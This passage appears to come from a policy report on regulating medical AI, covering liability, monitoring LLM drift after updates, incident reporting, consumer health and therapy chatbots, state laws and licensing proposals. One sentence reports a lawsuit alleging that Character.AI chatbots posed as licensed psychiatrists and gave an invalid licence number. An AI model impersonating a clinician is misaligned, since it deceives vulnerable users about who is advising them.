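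No court seems to have decided a malpractice case over a language model's clinical advice yet. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* still lists liability for harm from adaptive algorithms as unresolved. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha, writing in 2024, found so few decisions about AI that they studied 51 cases of injury linked to software more generally.

One earlier case shows that a software maker can face a claim over harm to a patient even when clinicians were the ones using its product. A patient in Virginia suffered brain damage after gallbladder surgery when staff didn't monitor his oxygen continuously. His guardian blamed the order screen in Cerner's hospital software, and in 2022 a federal appeals court revived the claim, which a lower court had dismissed. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida also let product liability claims over a companion chatbot proceed, so US courts may be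 growing more willing to treat software as a product.

However, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that a newspaper wasn't a defective product just because it printed a harmful health tip, which told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot company could argue that its output is also mere information. That argument seems weaker for software whose function is to generate text, but no court has ruled on it under the new directive.

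### Whether developers or clinicians should answer for performance

Provider groups pressed for more developer responsibility in their comments to the FDA in October 2026, arguing that the tools' makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya). The Federation of American Hospitals (2026) had taken a more balanced position in February, accepting that providers are responsible for the care they give but arguing that commercial developers must also be accountable for harm their products cause. MedTech Dive reported that in an earlier consultation, hospitals said rural facilities may not have the staff to oversee AI, and the American College of Surgeons wanted vendors, not clinicians, to monitor the tools after sale.

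Developers can reply that they don't control how a hospital uses their product. The hospital may write the prompts, choose which records the model sees and decide how long a doctor has to check each draft. A developer could test its software thoroughly and still be sued because a hospital never connected the medication list. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, told the FDA that there are few established protocols for who should monitor these tools once they are in use. It wants shared frameworks instead of burdensome mandates.

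The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include foundation model providers, asks the FDA to consider the whole route from an output to a clinical decision, including "the presence and qualifications of any human reviewer". This is sensible in principle, because a specialist with time to think does reduce risk. But if a maker can claim lower risk because a doctor will check the output, it should have to show how many errors doctors catch when they use its product. Otherwise the maker can sell the product with less evidence because a doctor will review its output, and the doctor takes the blame for any errors missed.

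Each side is right that it shouldn't answer for work it doesn't control. Only the maker can test the model thoroughly or repair it, so the maker should be responsible for errors that appear when a hospital uses the product as instructed. The hospital should be responsible for how it configures the product and for giving staff time to check the outputs. The doctor should be responsible for errors that a careful reader would have caught in the time available. In the warfarin case, all three might be liable to the patient.

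## Monitoring performance and managing model updates

A model's performance can change after a hospital has tested and launched it, because the supplier updates the model or because something changes at the hospital. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, separates these causes because they may need different checks.

### Why performance changes after launch

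Local changes are easy to overlook. The example hospital might extend its scribe, use (a), to a clinic where most visits need an interpreter. Someone might edit the prompt to shorten notes, which might then leave out more symptoms. A laboratory might adopt a new report format, and the model that drafts replies, use (b), might misread it. Doctors may also check drafts less carefully as they get used to them, so more errors reach the record even if the model makes no more than before.

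Older predictive models tend to get worse as patients change, because they were trained for one task on one population. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals can't assume the same of LLMs, which weren't trained for a particular hospital's patients. An LLM's performance depends more on its prompts, the setting and how current its medical knowledge is, so a hospital can't predict when it will get worse.

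Suppliers can update a model they host without changing how the hospital's software connects to it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) says that suppliers publish release notes but rarely disclose what has got worse. A product's name doesn't identify the version. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, points out that "GPT-4" referred to a series of releases whose behaviour differed materially.

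An update can raise average accuracy and still make some answers worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found this in tests that included mathematics and code. No single signal, including the new model's confidence, reliably predicted which answers would get worse, so a hospital has to compare the old and new answers case by case.

### One hospital's phone calls at three dates

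In *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured such a shift on clinical material. They gave GPT-4 transcripts of 321 follow-up calls from Jinling Hospital in China and asked it to work out whether the patient had died, gone into hospital, had surgery or taken medication, and whether the patient was the one speaking. They repeated the test on the same calls at three dates.

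| Date | Overall agreement with human reviewers | Sensitivity (share of "yes" answers found) | Specificity (share of "no" answers found) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 87.5% | 96.1% | 90.8% |
| January 2024 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 80.8% |
| April 2025 | 87.3% | 91.7% | 97.5% |

Between the first and last tests, the share of "yes" answers that the model missed rose from 3.9% to 8.3%. A hospital that tracked only overall agreement would not have noticed, because agreement dipped and then fully recovered. The increase matters a great deal if the hospital uses the model to find patients who have had complications. The team was promoting its own, more stable model, but the shifts in specificity are much too large to be chance.

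Evidence on medical advice is more limited. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* tested three chatbots on 12 scenarios in April 2024 and again in March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some new answers were closer to clinical guidelines and others further from them. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

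### Ways to look for errors

Planned monitoring seems to be rare even among authorised devices. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools had a plan for surveillance after launch. A hospital that does its own monitoring has four main methods:

| Method | Main cost | Blind spot |
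|---|---|---|
| Repeating a fixed test set | Clinicians' time to write and label the cases; repeats are cheap | New kinds of patient, and changes in how staff use the tool |
| Clinician review of sampled outputs | Clinicians' time, every month | Rare errors, and omissions if the reviewer has no recording |
| User reports | Little, beyond someone to read them | Errors that users don't notice or don't bother to report |
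| Model-based graders | Computing, plus clinicians to check the grader | Omissions, and changes in the grader itself |

A fixed test set is the best way to detect a supplier's update, because the inputs stay the same. The hospital could run the same 100 old cases every week and review each answer that changed. It should keep some cases out of prompt adjustment, because if staff adjust the prompt until the product answers the test cases correctly, those cases no longer give an independent measure of the product.

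Clinician review can reveal errors that affect current patients. In a 2024 pilot at the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of the rated drafts had an omission, 11.5% had a hallucination, and 5.3% had an error that posed a risk of serious harm if left uncorrected.

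Entering a rating took a median of 38 seconds, not counting the time to read the note, but most of the physicians rated fewer than the 20 notes the team had asked for, despite repeated reminders. They had volunteered for the pilot, so a hospital shouldn't expect busier or less interested colleagues to do more. *Beyond Time Saved* suggests a more demanding check, in which clinicians write their own brief version of about 1 note in 20 before they see the scribe's. This should reveal omissions that a doctor reading a fluent draft would miss.

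User reports are easy to collect, but a fall in their number may mean either that the model has improved or that people have stopped checking. The amount of editing is also hard to interpret. Physicians at Davis changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft and left 15% of drafts unchanged, but individual averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking the shares of heavily edited and unedited notes over time. A sudden change in either would be a reason to review more notes, but wouldn't reveal the cause.

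Model-based graders can read every note, which no group of clinicians could do, but they often can't tell when something is missing. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026), graders of eight designs did little better than chance at telling an intact note from the same note with a fact removed, though they were good at spotting added or altered content. In an audit of three commercial scribes, changing only the grader's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

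High agreement with clinicians can hide this weakness. If five of 100 notes are unsafe, and the grader passes all five and wrongly flags five safe ones, it still agrees with the clinicians on 90 notes.

Graders also change when their suppliers update them. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, made five comparisons between an older and a newer model and found a shift in how severely the model marked in all five. A hospital could therefore see its scribe's scores rise because the grader had become more lenient. The hospital can guard against this by keeping the grader on one version and regularly having it rescore a set of notes that clinicians have already labelled.

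Kellogg and colleagues propose that a grader screen every output and that people review the ones it flags. This saves time, but nobody would see the errors the grader missed. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians also review a random sample of unflagged outputs, without knowing the grader's verdict. A hospital that uses graders needs this second sample, especially for scribes, whose most common error at Davis was omission.

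### How many notes to review each month

Suppose serious errors in the example hospital's scribe notes rise from 1% to 3% after an update. The hospital reviews a random sample of notes each month and investigates when the number of serious errors reaches a set threshold. A lower threshold catches real problems sooner but causes more false alarms.

If errors are rare and independent, the number in a sample roughly follows a Poisson distribution. Its average, λ, is the number of notes reviewed multiplied by the error rate. The chance of finding at least *c* errors is:

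P(X ≥ *c*) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(*c*−1)/(*c*−1)!)

With 200 notes and an alarm at 6 errors, λ is 2 before the update and 6 after it:

- **False alarm at 1%:** 1 − e^(−2) × (1 + 2 + 2 + 1.33 + 0.67 + 0.27) = 1 − 0.135 × 7.27 ≈ 0.02
- **Correct alarm at 3%:** 1 − e^(−6) × (1 + 6 + 18 + 36 + 54 + 64.8) = 1 − 0.00248 × 179.8 ≈ 0.55

The same formula gives the results for a sample of 500:

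| Notes reviewed a month | Alarm at | False alarm in a month at 1% | Alarm in a month at 3% | Reviewers' time at 5 minutes a note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 errors | About 2% | About 55% | 17 hours |
| 500 | 10 errors | About 3% | About 93% | 42 hours |

The smaller sample would detect the rise within two months about 80% of the time. Whether that is soon enough depends on how many notes the scribe writes. At 100,000 notes a year, the update would add about 170 serious errors a month. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 18% with the smaller sample and 32% with the larger.

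If reviewers notice only half of the serious errors, this scheme's chance of catching the rise in a given month falls from 55% to about 8% with 200 notes, and from 93% to about 22% with 500. The hospital can recover much of the loss by basing the alarm threshold on the rate the same reviewers found in earlier months, instead of on an assumed true rate. With 500 notes, an alarm at 6 errors would then catch the rise about 76% of the time and give a false alarm in about 4% of months.

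A ten-doctor clinic can't spend 42 hours a month on this, but it could share the work with other clinics that use the same scribe and version. Kellogg and colleagues also suggest pooling findings across tasks. In their hypothetical example, a hospital finds a few cases of missing information in discharge summaries, visit notes and patient instructions. It sees the pattern only when it combines the three, and finds that the cause is inputs above a certain length.

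### What to do after an alarm

The hospital should first rerun its fixed test set. If the answers have got worse, the likely cause is a new model, prompt or filter. If they haven't, the hospital should look for new kinds of patient, changes in the records the model receives, or changes in how staff use it. If the hospital pauses the tool while it investigates, staff need to be able to manage without it. For this reason, Kellogg and colleagues recommend that professionals regularly practise important tasks without AI.

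Contracts that fix the model's version reduce unexpected changes by the supplier but don't prevent local changes. Refusing every update also means missing improvements, because newer versions are often better. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes seven versions of a scribe called Hyperscribe. Its developers combined users' feedback with controlled tests before each change, and median scores rose from 84% to 95%. Staff of the software company Canvas Medical helped write the study, so it is better evidence that such monitoring is practical than that the scribe is good.

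### What makers and hospitals must report

Device law requires reports of some harmful events, with different deadlines in the US and the EU:

| Who | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Device maker | 30 days for a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again; 5 working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm | 15 days for most serious incidents; 10 for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health; 2 for a serious public health threat |
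| Hospital | 10 working days to report a death to the FDA and the maker, or a serious injury to the maker | No general duty under the Medical Device Regulation, though some countries impose one |

These are maximum time limits, and the EU expects makers to report some incidents sooner. US hospitals may report malfunctions that hurt nobody, but don't have to. The US reporting duty doesn't cover doctors' offices. Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, EU hospitals will also have to tell the providers of those systems about serious incidents.

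The US reporting system works best when a device visibly breaks. Any nurse can see that a pump has stopped, but a paragraph from a language model can look normal even when it omits a drug interaction. The doctor may see the error as their own and never report the software. Anyone who does report it has to describe the problem largely in free text. The FDA's form has fields for details such as a device's model and serial number, but none specifically for the prompt, the foundation model's version or the original output. Without those details, the maker may not be able to reproduce the error, and an analyst can't easily group similar reports.

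Individual reports also can't show that an error rate has risen from 1% to 3%, because nobody reports how many notes had no errors. A hospital whose contract gives it full audit logs can at least attach them as evidence to its own reports.

The US has no dedicated channel for reporting problems with an LLM that isn't a medical device. If the example hospital's scribe records an allergy the patient doesn't have and the patient is harmed, the hospital can tell the vendor and record the event in its own safety system. Some states require hospitals to report certain serious events, whatever the cause. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend sharing AI incidents voluntarily and without identifying details, for example through patient safety organisations, which collect confidential reports from providers. None of this ensures that other hospitals using the same scribe will hear about the error.

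The EU has a similar gap for software outside both device law and the high-risk categories. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but they might never learn of a hospital's faulty note.

### What followed the FDA's 2025 request for comment

In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect and respond to drift. The comment period closed that December, and the agency doesn't seem to have published a direct response or any new monitoring requirement since.

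Its August 2026 discussion paper on generative devices raises open questions on this subject. According to Covington, the paper asks how makers can detect updates to another company's foundation model, and mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. Arnold & Porter report that it also asks how to divide monitoring among makers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and standards bodies.

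As far as public sources show in early December 2026, the FDA hasn't published its final guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life either. It issued the draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, in January 2025 and marked it "Not for implementation". The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final version on the agency's second-priority list. In April 2026, the director of the FDA's device centre said the centre still planned to issue it, MedTech Dive reported.

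*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that the guidance has since moved up to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027, which runs to the end of September 2027. Draft guidance on generative AI is on the same list. If the FDA meets both goals, device makers would have clearer expectations within a year, but neither document would require anyone to monitor an AI scribe that isn't a medical device.

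## Health and therapy chatbots used directly by the public

When someone asks a consumer chatbot about a symptom, usually no hospital has tested the product and no clinician reads the answer before the person acts on it. The person decides what to tell the model, whether to believe the answer and what to do next. If the advice is wrong, no hospital safety team investigates, and the company may never find out. Malpractice law and clinicians' professional duties mostly don't apply, which leaves device law, privacy law, product liability, consumer protection law and a few new state laws.

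### The products launched in 2026

OpenAI first opened ChatGPT Health, which draws on users' own medical records and wellness apps, to a small group in January 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reported that over 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. The company didn't offer the product in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, and gave no reason.

In July, OpenAI began offering Health in ChatGPT to all US adults with a ChatGPT account, including a free one. By then, more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). That figure includes people who only ask questions, so the number who have connected their records will be much smaller.

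The July version also made the health product much less separate from the ordinary chatbot. More than 70% of early users' health conversations had taken place outside the separate health area, so ChatGPT can now use connected records in any conversation if the user permits it. For example, it can use a list of allergies when the user asks for a recipe. OpenAI didn't repeat its disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment in the July announcement, but said that ChatGPT "can still make mistakes" and doesn't replace medical professionals.

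Anthropic and Amazon also launched health tools for consumers in early 2026 (DHInsights, 2026). In March, the health research group KFF found that 32% of US adults had used AI for health information or advice in the previous year (Tanatarova, 2026, *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*).

Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reports that some Americans use chatbots to diagnose themselves, which the disclaimers warn against. Nearly all of those who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. This is weak evidence of quality, because people may also find a plausible wrong answer helpful.

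### What happens when the public uses the models

Bean and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether LLMs help ordinary people judge symptoms. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home.

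On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and worse at naming relevant conditions. Participants often left out important details, and they failed to pick out the right suggestion when the model made one.

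All three models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. But the main problem was communication, and a model that asks better questions might fix that, while one that only knows more medicine won't necessarily. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with current models. A larger Chinese trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, compared an LLM with ordinary internet search in 6,360 people. It finished in July 2025, but its results don't seem to have been published.

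### Missed emergencies and false alarms

Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Under-triage sends a patient to care that is too slow, and over-triage sends them to care they don't need. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the January version of ChatGPT Health for both errors. Doctors wrote 60 short cases, and the team ran each in 16 variants that changed details such as the patient's race, sex and access to care. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going straight to an emergency department.

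ChatGPT Health under-triaged clear emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), advising care within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged non-urgent cases in 83 of 128 responses (65%), mostly by suggesting a routine appointment, but sent none of these cases to an emergency department.

The widely reported 52% figure depends on only two illnesses. ChatGPT under-triaged in 28 of 32 responses about a severe asthma attack and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, such as stroke, it missed none in 128 responses.

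The test format matters too. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the four emergency cases, the models' under-triage rate changed with the way they had to answer:

| How the case was written and answered | Under-triage rate |
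|---|---|
| Original wording, fixed choice of four levels | 17% |
| Patient's own style, fixed choice of four levels | 21% |
| Patient's own style, free answer | 50% |

Every free-form answer that counted as under-triage still told the patient to see a doctor soon, typically the same day. Many also told the patient to go to an emergency department under certain conditions, such as a high glucose reading. The graders had to reduce this advice to a single urgency level and chose "within 24–48 hours". A physician who checked a sample disagreed with the original study's label for the asthma case.

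So the 52% figure isn't a reliable estimate of how often ChatGPT misses emergencies. The replication doesn't show that ChatGPT Health catches them reliably either, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the underlying models and not the product. Neither study let the patient answer a follow-up question, as people do when they use a chatbot.

Newer models still make triage mistakes. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4.7% of its answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. On high-risk questions the rates rose to 8%, 16% and 22%, although each of these rates is based on only 50 answers.

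More worryingly, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT's crisis-line banner appeared inconsistently in cases of suicidal thinking. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 versions of the case that described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 that added normal laboratory results. Across 14 further cases of suicidal thinking, it appeared in only four, and less reliably when the patient had a method in mind. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test this because the banner is part of the product, not the model. OpenAI may have fixed the problem since, but there seems to be no published repeat of the test.

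### Evidence that chatbots help

A randomised study of Google's health app supports the idea that better questions help. Google offered the study to 5,960 US adults, and participants used either a basic chatbot or one of two agents that guided them through preparing for a medical visit. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports that people who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more complete than the basic chatbot's and about as safe. The study didn't measure whether the visits went better.

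In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered some patients at a large public hospital in China a chatbot before their appointments, in an experiment covering more than 10,000 visits. Only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it, but the share of visits ending in a prescription still fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share with a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points from 23%.

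The chatbot had pushed patients in that direction. It added a warning to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of liability, since a company is more likely to be sued over a drug than over an unnecessary test. Fewer antibiotics may well be good for patients in a hospital that overprescribes them, but the study can't show whether the missing prescriptions were needed. Patients offered the chatbot were also less satisfied with their visits and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice.

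*Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Cheng, 2026) describes a study in which a symptom checker reduced uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of care. The result may not apply to open-ended chatbots, because many symptom checkers follow a structured set of questions.

People with poor access to care have the most to gain, but there is little direct evidence about them. The Chinese patients already had appointments, and Google's participants were preparing for visits. For someone who can't get an appointment, a chatbot should be compared with a web search or no help, and Bean and colleagues found that the older models did no better than people's usual sources.

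### The first trial of a generative therapy chatbot

Researchers at Dartmouth published the first randomised trial of a generative therapy chatbot, Therabot, in 2025. They had trained it on therapy conversations that experts wrote for the purpose, after earlier versions trained on online forums and therapy transcripts gave unsafe or useless answers. The trial enrolled 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list.

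Among participants with depression, scores on a 27-point scale fell by 7.9 points over eight weeks in the Therabot group and by 4.2 points in the waiting-list group. The widely quoted 51% reduction in depression symptoms overstates Therabot's effect, because people on the waiting list improved more than half as much without it. The 3.7-point difference between the groups is still large enough to matter. Anxiety and eating disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot.

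The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, which is an easy comparison because people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the work, also told the FDA's advisers that staff monitored all messages in near real time and stepped in when needed. They did so 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct inappropriate answers. The trial is good evidence for a purpose-built chatbot monitored by staff, but much weaker evidence for a general chatbot used without monitoring. Therabot's underlying models are also several generations old.

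### Harms and lawsuits

Steptoe notes that a 2025 list in *Harvard Business Review* ranked therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI. In October 2025, OpenAI disclosed that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. Most of them were presumably already in distress, so the figure measures how many people the chatbot could help or harm, not how many it has harmed.

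About a dozen cases over ChatGPT's alleged role in suicides and other mental health harms are now before one court in San Francisco. Two other lawsuits concern physical illness. In July 2026, a Florida man alleged that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment for what turned out to be a clot in his lungs, Tanatarova reports. In October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for coming off her anti-seizure medication and was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

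These are allegations, and lawsuits can't show how common such harm is. But a chatbot that answers millions of questions well could still give a few people a dangerous plan, with no pharmacist or doctor there to stop them from following it.

### What the FDA's advisers said in November 2025

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. At the time, the agency had not authorised any, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The chair said at the start that the meeting wouldn't focus on general-purpose chatbots, the kind most people use.

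The FDA asked about an imaginary prescription chatbot that treats major depression in adults who aren't in therapy. Members thought it could shorten waits and reach rural areas, but worried that it would miss signs of self-harm, give false advice or encourage dependence. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records several conditions that they wanted:

- a clinician examines the patient first, partly to rule out physical causes,
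- the patient and clinician agree in advance what to do if symptoms get worse,
- trials use a better comparison than a waiting list, and count the warning signs that the device missed,
- the label makes clear that the user isn't talking to a human therapist.

The committee was much less comfortable with selling such a device over the counter. Members would consider it only for mild depression that a clinician had already diagnosed. They thought current AI couldn't reliably diagnose depression by itself, and they objected most to a device that would diagnose and treat several conditions. For children and adolescents, they wanted large trials run by specialists and continuous oversight by a clinician.

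Their advice doesn't bind the FDA. The conditions are demanding for a company that wants to call its product a treatment, but they may not apply at all to one that makes no such claim. A teenager can already discuss depression with a general chatbot that has met none of them.

### State laws on AI therapy and false credentials

Several states have acted without waiting for the FDA. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, and Steptoe reports that Rhode Island followed in June 2026. Nevada and Utah took different approaches, and California has focused on products falsely presented as clinicians.

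| Law | What it does | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 1806, since August 2025 | Bans offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it; bars professionals from letting AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients | State professional regulator; up to $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada AB 406, since July 2025 | Bans claims that an AI system can provide mental health care, and systems specifically programmed to provide it | Civil penalties of up to $15,000 per violation |
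| Utah HB 452, since May 2025 | Allows mental health chatbots, but they must disclose that they are AI; restricts advertising and the sale of users' data | State consumer protection division; up to $2,500 per violation |
| California AB 489, since January 2026 | Bans terms, phrases and design features that imply care from a licensed professional | State licensing boards |

Illinois bars AI from therapeutic conversation even when a clinician supervises. Limbic's voice agent would therefore be hard to offer there, even though the FDA accepted it into its TEMPO pilot, because the FDA's decision not to enforce its own rules doesn't override state law. But Illinois exempts self-help material that isn't presented as therapy, and Nevada's ban on products covers only systems built for mental health care. A general chatbot that comforts someone after a bereavement probably falls outside both bans.

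Utah's law is narrower but more practical. A supplier can defend itself against some claims if it has filed a written safety policy with the state and follows it. The policy must cover matters such as testing and the involvement of licensed therapists. This gives suppliers a reason to take these measures instead of just avoiding the word "therapy".

AB 489 covers all of healthcare. A chatbot that introduced itself as a psychiatrist would break it, but one that called itself a "wellness guide" might not, even if its advice were just as bad. Older laws can also apply to impersonation. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI for the unauthorised practice of medicine, alleging that its chatbots posed as licensed psychiatrists and that one gave an invalid licence number.

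Another California law, SB 243, applies to companion chatbots regardless of any medical claims. Since January 2026, it has required their operators to maintain a procedure for responding to suicidal users. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement doesn't depend on a state agency.

### What consumer protection law can reach

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can act against deceptive claims whether or not a product is a medical device. A company that advertises a health benefit needs evidence for it. In 2015, for example, the FTC took action against the sellers of two apps that claimed to detect melanoma from photographs. Yet when researchers at Northwestern recently tested ten AI apps that analyse photographs for skin cancer, none met benchmarks for accuracy, Tanatarova reports.

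Leaving out important information can also be deceptive. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). Iowa filed its own suit in October. If these cases succeed, a general disclaimer won't protect a company that knew of a specific danger and didn't disclose it.

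The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which are those that cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. An unreliable crisis banner could in principle qualify. So far, the FTC has ordered seven companies with companion chatbots to hand over information for an inquiry, without accusing them of wrongdoing. It generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, though many states can.

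These powers work after the event and don't require companies to test a chatbot before release. A company that admits its chatbot makes mistakes may not have deceived anyone when the chatbot makes one.

### Disclaimers, wellness labels and access to information

Critics argue that disclaimers and wellness labels let companies offer medical help without medical evidence. At the FDA's meeting, Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research said that wellness and mental health treatment overlap, and that a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. The label the company chose at launch stays the same when this happens. The evidence on use supports Zuckerman, since people do ask chatbots for diagnoses.

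Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a support app called Ash, told the same meeting that unmet need is driving people to generative AI and that low-risk wellness products shouldn't face overly prescriptive new rules. Hull has a commercial interest, but KFF also found evidence of unmet need, with lower-income adults more likely to cite cost and access as reasons for turning to AI or social media for health information. Rules can also lead companies to withdraw products. Woebot, an older therapy chatbot that relied mostly on scripted replies, closed its app in 2025, and its founder largely blamed the cost of meeting FDA requirements.

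The Illinois ban suggests that a badly aimed rule can take away a purpose-built app and leave people using chatbots the rule doesn't cover. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that people who downloaded Ash in Illinois got a message saying the law had banned it but left other chatbots alone. A user who loses the app won't necessarily find a therapist and may open ChatGPT instead. ChatGPT has a wider range of uses, and the Illinois law places no specific duty on it as long as it doesn't claim to offer therapy.

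The concern about losing useful information is strongest when chatbots explain things, such as what a high ferritin result means or what to ask at an appointment. Requiring a clinical trial before a chatbot could answer such questions would deprive the public of a lot of useful information for little gain in safety. The concern is much weaker when a chatbot gives someone a schedule for stopping a seizure drug or fails to show a suicidal user a crisis line. A company can test how its product handles those situations without withdrawing general health information.

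## Proposals for closing the gaps

No regulator has to check the medical advice that general-purpose chatbots give, or the software that hospitals buy but device law doesn't cover. Proposed changes range from licensing models the way states license doctors to cutting existing rules. Most have not been put into practice, but Utah has let an AI system handle prescription renewals since January 2026.

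### Licensing models as clinicians

Device law works best for a product with one narrow task and one manufacturer. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that nobody is clearly accountable when several companies contribute to a generative product. Doctors, like generative products, do many different tasks, and states license the doctor instead of each task.

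David Blumenthal and Bakul Patel, a former head of digital health at the FDA, proposed in 2024 that regulators treat generative AI more like a clinician, and returned to the subject in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026. Bressman, Shachar and Stern also argued for licensing in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025). A later brief from Penn LDI proposed that a new federal board run the licensing system, with the FDA keeping its premarket role so that developers wouldn't have to apply to 50 states, and state medical boards supervising the models afterwards (Pearson, *Call gets louder to license medical GenAI like any human healthcare professional*).

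Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published the most detailed version in *JAMA* in April 2026. It is mainly for software that acts without a clinician's supervision. Bergman explained the steps to Penn LDI:

1. The model scores at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialty exams.
2. It works in a clinic under supervision, and clinicians review a set number of its cases.
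3. It receives a licence for a defined scope in that setting. For example, it might take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe.
4. The licence expires after a year or two unless the regulator renews it, and monitoring continues throughout.

Under one proposal, Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the health department, funded by developers' fees, and its certification would bind the states. Global Relay's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions* reports that some companies are also lobbying for a single national licence because state-by-state approval slows them down.

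Requiring models to pass a medical exam would do very little, because leading models already score near the maximum on such questions and a pass mark at the human median would exclude almost none of them. An employer can also infer more from a doctor's pass, because the doctor has spent years examining patients. Bean and colleagues' trial showed that a model can do well on its own and still be little help to the public.

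The supervised period would be more useful, but it could easily miss a rare fault. If a model gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 consultations and clinicians review 2,000 of its cases, they have about an 18% chance of seeing the fault. A doctor with the same fault who saw 4,000 patients a year would make the mistake every two or three years, while a model with five million consultations a year would make it 500 times a year. But the developer can correct a model's fault everywhere at once, which nobody can do with a habit that thousands of doctors share.

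A model can't lose its livelihood either, though its maker can lose revenue, and Bergman wants the hospital or clinic that uses the model to carry real responsibility. Colleagues can see a suspended doctor's patients, but a regulator might hesitate to suspend a model because that could remove the only source of care in hundreds of places that have lost their doctors.

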